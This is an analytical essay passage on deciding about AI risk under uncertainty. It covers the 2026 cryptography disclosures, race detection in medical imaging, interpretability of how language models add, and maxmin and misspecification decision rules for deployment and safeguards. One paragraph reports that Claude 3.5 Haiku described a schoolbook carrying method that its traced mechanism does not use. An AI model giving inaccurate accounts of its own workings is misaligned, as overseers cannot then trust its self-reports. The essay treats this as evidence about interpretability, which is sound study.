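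Narayanan and Kapoor also think that those who want to restrict AI must justify their figures, because a state should not limit people's freedom based on guesses. A reader commenting on the essay objects that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a confident judgement about a risk that they say nobody can estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

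Part of the disagreement is about what the probabilities are for. A government may need evidence that most citizens could accept, while an individual observer only needs the best estimate she can make. She can't avoid making one, because treating a risk as negligible is also an estimate. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3 per cent is of little use to her if equally careful people give figures a hundred times smaller.

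Dividing the path to harm into steps helps because Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies much more to some steps than to others. Testers can measure whether an ability exists and how well it carries over to new tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of such milestones are useful. Smaller harms, such as fraud and computer break-ins, have long records. The evidence is thinnest for unprecedented catastrophes, so an observer should report her estimates for those separately, with the range of assumptions behind them.

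### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders do not know how the attacks work or how the models found them.

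The statement followed a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic had announced a different result, a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (2026), by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, reported that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to those newer standards, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

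Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so an attack on the encryption that becomes practical in five years already threatens messages that must stay secret for twenty.

#### What the official response adds

Suppose an outsider considers three possibilities: the findings will not hold up, they are real but nobody can yet exploit them in practice, or they allow attacks now. She starts with credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. She then learns that the NSA has issued an urgent call and that both companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. She gives this response a probability of 0.05 if the findings are mistaken, 0.5 if they are real but impractical, and 0.9 if they allow attacks now. Her credences become 0.04, 0.74 and 0.22.

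The response is useful evidence because it is expensive and because the NSA's cryptographers could probably detect a mistake. She can be fairly confident that the weaknesses exist. She is also less sure than before that nobody could use them now, since her credence that someone could has risen from 0.1 to 0.22.

She then has to decide how much weight to give the companies' reassurance. She is 95 per cent sure they would offer it if the findings were mistaken or impractical. The table shows how her conclusion depends on what they would have said if attacks were already possible.

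| Chance of the same reassurance if attacks were possible now | Her credence that attacks are possible now |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 22% |

There is reason to doubt the lowest figure, because the companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and both had an interest in avoiding panic. But a false reassurance would badly damage their reputations if attacks followed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, concludes that the companies' statement strongly suggests a cryptographic catastrophe is not imminent. That reading is reasonable, but it adds no evidence because it rests on the same statement.

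If both companies separately found the same weakness, it is less likely to be a mistake, though similar models might make similar mistakes. Other laboratories could then probably find it too, which raises the chance that somebody will use it. The companies did not disclose whether they found the same one, but they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They also wrote that the newer standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses, so the chance that defences will fail depends largely on how quickly everyone else adopts them.

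#### What outsiders can infer about the models

Outsiders can infer less about the models' abilities than about the weaknesses. They don't know how much the researchers guided the models, how many attempts failed or what the work cost. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is a better guide. It openly described two attacks in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. These earlier results make it more believable that the models found something real in December, but they also show that a substantial mathematical advance may have no immediate practical effect.

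#### What market prices add

Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during the week while cybersecurity shares soared. These movements show that investors thought the risk had risen or expected others to think so. Most of them were presumably relying on the same public statements as everyone else, so an outsider who has already updated on those statements should not count the prices as separate confirmation.

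Prices are also hard to convert into probabilities. After the joint statement, bitcoin rose 3 per cent, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Suppose a broken signature scheme would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else affected its price. The rise would then mean investors had lowered their probability of a break by at most about 3 percentage points, and the fall would mean they had changed their minds within hours. More likely, much of the movement was noise. The companies had not disclosed whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected.

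The companies could provide better evidence without revealing the full method. If an attack works in practice, they could break a public challenge, such as forging a signature for a key that independent cryptographers had chosen. Anyone could check the forgery, as they could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. However, the demonstration would also reveal to attackers which algorithm was weak.

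## What is an explanation worth, and how should one act without it?

An observer can learn from an explanation where an ability will fail, whether it threatens anyone, and how to reduce any danger. But explanations take time and money to find, and she often has to act before she has one.

### Reading race from medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a medical image, which radiologists have generally assumed nobody can do. The researchers trained networks on images from patients who had reported their race, then tested them on other patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random patient from a group a higher score than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

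For Black patients, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from other collections. They scored about 0.9 on X-rays of the hand and neck, and 0.81 on mammograms. A quirk of one hospital could not explain these results.

To find out what the networks were using, Gichoya and colleagues then tested how well various cues predicted race without the image.

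| Possible cue | AUC from the cue alone |
|---|---|
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| The patient's diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | up to 0.65 |

Damaging the images did not reveal the cue either. The networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which should have removed most information about bone density. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Some networks still worked when the images were so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

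The researchers doubted that differences in how hospitals took the images explained the ability, because it carried over between hospitals and persisted when they trained networks on images from a single machine or site. In two of the collections, staff had also imaged all patients in the same places and by the same procedures, presumably regardless of race.

Gichoya and colleagues called their finding "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. If those models could recognise race, they might be using it, and nobody knew which part of the image to remove to stop them. But the researchers did not measure any new disparity in diagnosis, and a network that can infer race does not necessarily use it to diagnose patients. The finding was a good reason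 to measure diagnostic errors separately for each racial group, as the researchers recommended, which can be done without knowing how the models recognise race.

### A partial explanation

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the cue was in the shades of grey rather than the structure of the body. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report that it partly was, since counting the pixels of each shade is enough to identify race. Such a cue would largely survive cropping.

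Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view contribute a great deal. X-rays pass through the patient from back to front in one common view and from front to back in the other, which is usual for people too ill to stand. If hospitals use the two views at different rates for different groups, a network can infer something about race from the view. Gichoya and colleagues had dismissed this kind of explanation partly because they assumed that imaging procedures did not vary with race.

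The explanation suggested a remedy. A diagnostic model gives each image a score and reports a disease if the score is above a threshold. Lotter chose a separate threshold for each view, which reduced the gap between racial groups in missed diagnoses. A hospital could make this simple adjustment to reduce part of the risk, which had previously seemed to come from something spread through the whole image that nobody could remove.

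Other evidence supports the explanation but leaves it incomplete. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an AI system to describe how X-rays that a network confidently labelled "White" differed from those it labelled "Asian". Many of the differences concerned medical devices, such as the position of a breathing tube, rather than anatomy. The researchers conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors. That conclusion is too strong. Their system finds differences between sets of images, which may not be what caused the network's choices, and its top answer was right only 47 per cent of the time on their own benchmark. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the signal in heart scans was mostly outside the heart, in image artefacts but also in fat under the skin, which is part of anatomy.

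The evidence is mixed on whether diagnostic models actually use race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* trained many versions of a model that detects enlarged hearts, varying how much information about race each version retained. The more a version retained, the less fair its errors tended to be, so this model appeared to use race as a shortcut. Some versions were fairer without being less accurate. But Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network with several precautions against bias and found that its internal features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

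In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no significant racial difference in how well any model ranked patients with a disease above patients without it. But each model used one threshold for everyone, and false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the group with the most false alarms typically had 12 more per 100 disease-free images than the group with the fewest.

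A hospital can correct this kind of difference by adjusting thresholds, without retraining the model. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the trained image network with one with random parameters, so the gap does not seem to depend on anything the network had learned about race. The view does not fully explain the gap either. When the researchers compared only patients of similar age with the same view, the gap was still significant in 88 models. The tests could also have missed modest differences in ranking, so they do not show that the models rank all groups equally well.

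Four years of research have only partly explained the original ability. Researchers know much more about the harm, mostly from measuring errors. The partial explanation was useful mainly because it suggested what to change.

### How language models add

When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A system's own account of its method is therefore weak evidence about that method.

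The researchers could also see the ability carry over to new settings. The component for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. An observer who had seen only correct sums would probably not have guessed that the model uses the same component for dates in references.

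Researchers disagree about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by rotating these points like the hands of a clock. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) cites a study that found several independent mechanisms, each flawed, that together favour the right answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms as still debated. Some of these accounts may be compatible, since they describe different models or levels of detail, but they could lead an observer to expect different errors.

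An explanation is most useful when it predicts where the ability will fail. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding (2026)* describes a circuit of 28 neurons that the model Llama-3.1-8B uses to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The paper argues that such a circuit justifies trusting the model on new kinds of addition, provided the model continues to use the circuit and the circuit controls the answer.

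That condition often fails. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. The median model solved 87 per cent of the problems in digits but 36 per cent in English, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

To see why, the researchers swapped plus and minus signs in problems written with digits and estimated which 1 per cent of each model's units contributed most to the change in its answer. In every model, the units used for English overlapped most with this digit circuit, followed by those used for Spanish and then Italian. On individual problems, a model that barely used its digit circuit almost always failed. A model that used the circuit was more likely to succeed, but it could still fail for other reasons.

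An observer can therefore use the circuit to predict failure more confidently than success. Suppose the circuit is active on half the problems, and the model solves 60 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the rest, or 31 per cent overall. If she accepts answers only when the circuit is active, 60 per cent of them will be correct, which is much better but still far from reliable.

She might do as well without looking inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. Using both predicted success better than using either alone. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the relationship should hold, and that knowing which units a model uses does not reveal what those units compute.

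Even a complete set of correct rules may not be enough to predict a model's performance. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs (2026)* trained a very small model on every two-digit addition, which includes all 200 combinations of two digits with or without a carry. The model had therefore seen every step it would need for longer sums. It still failed on three-digit problems, and it could fail on familiar numbers in a different layout. Someone who knew only that the model had learned all the rules would have predicted success.

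All these cases involve simple arithmetic, and most involve small or mid-sized models. An observer should use such explanations to choose better tests, not to replace testing.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments they cannot explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and that they still use lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding why it helps. He argues that it would have been wrong to withhold these drugs until somebody could explain them. In his view, we should judge a medical AI system by carefully testing how accurate it is at a specific task.

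In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists normally need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. This is known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. Neither kind of evidence is normally enough alone, because a correlation may be due to a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by another.

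The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because evidence can show that a mechanism exists without showing what it is. In a large randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so if those patients do much better, the drug is probably acting on them somehow. If the thesis requires only this kind of evidence, it allows doctors to use aspirin. Requiring the details of the mechanism would have denied patients a useful drug for decades.

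The thesis matters more when there is no randomised trial. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe such a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that made it accurate. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it might have learned the same pattern and others they could not see.

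London's argument therefore works best when people use a system in the way they tested it. Accuracy on past patients does not show what will happen once doctors start acting on the predictions. To find out, a hospital needs either to run a trial of the system in use or to understand the mechanism well enough to predict the effect.

### When a wrong explanation is worse than none

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy. The two who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely in the 1790s, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

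Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many people believed that lemon juice worked because it was acidic. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. This seemed safe because limes are at least as acidic. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed most of it. Few people noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors got fresh food more often. Then scurvy broke out on long polar expeditions that carried lime juice. Some doctors concluded that citrus fruit did not prevent scurvy and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition inspected its tinned food carefully and still had an outbreak.

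An admiral who admitted he did not know why lemons worked would have had good reason to test limes before relying on them. The acid theory made the test seem unnecessary. Lind's trial had even provided evidence against the theory, because the vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid he tested did not work as well as the fruit.

A theory can also be partly right and still mislead. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

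An observer of an AI system takes the same risk if she applies an explanation to a new kind of task only because it fits the successes she has already seen.

### What finding out is worth

Suppose the evaluator must decide whether to deploy a system. If it is safe, deploying it gains 10 units of value. If it is harmful, deploying it loses 100. Not deploying it gains and loses nothing. She thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that it is harmful, so the expected value of deploying is

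0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2

This is above zero, so she should deploy it if she has to decide now and wants to maximise expected value. If she could first learn for certain whether the system is harmful, she would deploy it only if it were safe, and her expected value would be 0.92 × 10 = 9.2. Learning the truth is therefore worth 9.2 − 1.2 = 8.0, and she should give up no more than that for any explanation or test that bears only on this decision.

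| Chance of harm | Expected value of deploying | Better choice now | Value of learning the truth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | Deploy | 2.0 |
| 8% | 1.2 | Deploy | 8.0 |
| 9.1% | 0 | Either | 9.1 |
| 20% | −12 | Do not deploy | 8.0 |
| 50% | −45 | Do not deploy | 5.0 |

Information is worth most when the decision is close. If an agent is already fairly sure that the system is safe, or that it is dangerous, she will probably make the same choice whatever she learns.

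Real investigations are imperfect. Suppose researchers who study the system's internals would raise the alarm for 80 per cent of harmful systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the evaluator deploys only when they raise no alarm, her expected value is 0.828 × 10 − 0.016 × 100, or 6.7, which makes the study worth about 5.5. If the researchers would raise the alarm for 10 per cent of harmful and safe systems alike, the study would be worth nothing, however much she learned about how the system works.

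Waiting also costs money. If each month costs 1 unit, a study worth 5.5 units justifies waiting five months, but not six. If nobody studies the system in the meantime, she pays for the delay and gets nothing in return.

### Choosing by the worst case

So far the evaluator has had a single figure for the chance of harm, but without an explanation she may feel able to say only that it lies between 2 and 20 per cent. The expected value of deploying then ranges from 7.8 to −12.

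Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The agent has a set of probabilities instead of one. She calculates the expected value of each action under every probability in the set, takes the lowest as the action's value, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

value of an action = lowest expected utility under any probability in the set

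Deploying has a value of −12 and not deploying has a value of 0, so a maxmin agent does not deploy.

The rule accounts for a common preference that ordinary expected utility does not. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because both red and black would have to be less likely than 50 per cent. A maxmin agent whose probabilities for red run from 30 to 70 per cent values either bet on the second urn as if its chance of winning were 30 per cent.

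Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. The most distinctive condition is that she never dislikes hedging. If she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, she must like splitting her stake between them at least as much as either bet, since she then gets half the prize whichever colour comes up.

An evaluator who compares only full deployment and no deployment may miss a better option. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people often overlook possible actions as well as possible outcomes. Suppose she can release the system with safeguards that reduce the gain to 6 and the loss to 15.

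| Option | Expected value at 2% | At 8% | At 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without safeguards | 7.8 | 1.2 | −12 | −12 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent now chooses to deploy with safeguards, and so does an agent who maximises expected value and puts the chance of harm at 8 per cent. The two would disagree only if the second agent put that chance below about 4.5 per cent, because the safeguards would then lower expected value.

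### Allowing for a wrong model

A maxmin agent is only as safe as her set of probabilities. If the true chance of harm is 40 per cent, a range of 2 to 20 per cent will not protect her. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci address this in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Their agent has a set of models but suspects that all of them are wrong. She therefore also considers probabilities outside the set, and counts each one for less the further it is from her nearest model:

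value of an action = lowest, over all probabilities *p*, of (expected utility under *p* + λ × distance from *p* to the nearest model)

In the best-known version, the distance is KL divergence, computed here with natural logarithms. The number λ measures how much she trusts her models. She takes even distant possibilities seriously when λ is small, but ignores everything outside the set when it is very large, and the rule then becomes maxmin.

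The table applies the rule to an evaluator whose only model gives an 8 per cent chance of harm.

| λ | Value of deploying without safeguards | Value of deploying with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (complete trust) | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | −4.9 | 4.1 |
| 20 | −50.4 | 3.2 |

When λ is 100, the probability that gives the lowest total is about 21 per cent, so she judges deployment without safeguards as if harm were much more likely than her model implies. The value of deploying with safeguards hardly changes, because a mistake about the chance of harm matters less when the loss is small. An observer who distrusts her model should therefore prefer actions whose results would be tolerable even if the model were wrong.

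Like the catch-all hypothesis, this rule allows for explanations that nobody has listed, but it requires no prior or likelihood for them. Instead, she has to choose λ, and the theory doesn't determine which value is right. She also has to list the possible outcomes and how bad each would be. If the system could cause a kind of harm she has never considered, the calculation will omit it whatever value of λ she chooses.

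### Are these rules too cautious?

Maxmin ignores how plausible each probability is. Suppose an evaluator has 99 per cent credence that the chance of harm is 2 per cent, and 1 per cent credence that it is 20 per cent. Her average is 2.2 per cent, and deploying has an expected value of 7.6. A maxmin agent who includes both figures in her set still declines to deploy. Someone could stop almost any project by persuading such an agent to add one pessimistic figure.

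A common compromise gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. With a range of 2 to 20 per cent, an agent who does this deploys the unguarded system if she weights the worst case below about 39 per cent. But that weight is as hard to justify as λ. A defender of maxmin would reply that the agent should include only probabilities she takes seriously, and that the exact set matters less when the worst outcome is irreversible.

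These rules can also make inaction look safer than it is. The evaluator valued not deploying at exactly 0, but people may suffer because a useful system is unavailable. For example, a hospital with too few radiologists may miss tumours that an unexplained system would have found. If going without the system had a value of −15, deploying it would be better even in the worst case, which has a value of −12. Maxmin lets her include such harms, but she has to remember to do so. If she is uncertain how much harm inaction would cause, she should give its value a range too.

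Caution is most reasonable when waiting has few downsides, the harm cannot be undone, and somebody is using the time to learn more. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for waiting is weaker, and the agent should look for a partial measure.

### Precautionary safeguards in practice

Anthropic took such a partial measure when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's safety policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. But it had clearly ruled the ability out for earlier models and could no longer do so, so it applied the protections and called the step precautionary and provisional.

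The measures included filters to block dangerous exchanges about such weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters. Most users would rarely notice them. Anthropic relied on tests and did not claim to understand how the model did what it could do. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

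Under this approach, uncertainty about a dangerous ability is a reason to apply safeguards. The evaluator's table shows why that can be sensible even for someone who isn't especially cautious. Safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above a few per cent, and a developer that can't rule out an ability can rarely be confident that the chance is lower. Applying the safeguards early also gave Anthropic time to study the model without withholding it.

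In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It applied the corresponding safeguards although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

The approach is harder to sustain when the required measure is burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped an earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This extends the objection about what is lost by waiting to a whole industry. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could no longer use its tests for biological risk to make a strong case that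 a model was safe, but that the tests did not prove the model was dangerous either.

Precautionary safeguards also protect only against harms someone has foreseen. A filter for questions about biological weapons will do little if the unexplained ability turns out to be dangerous in some other way. A developer that uses such a safeguard should therefore keep looking for unexpected behaviour after release, and state in advance what evidence would lead it to strengthen or remove the safeguard.
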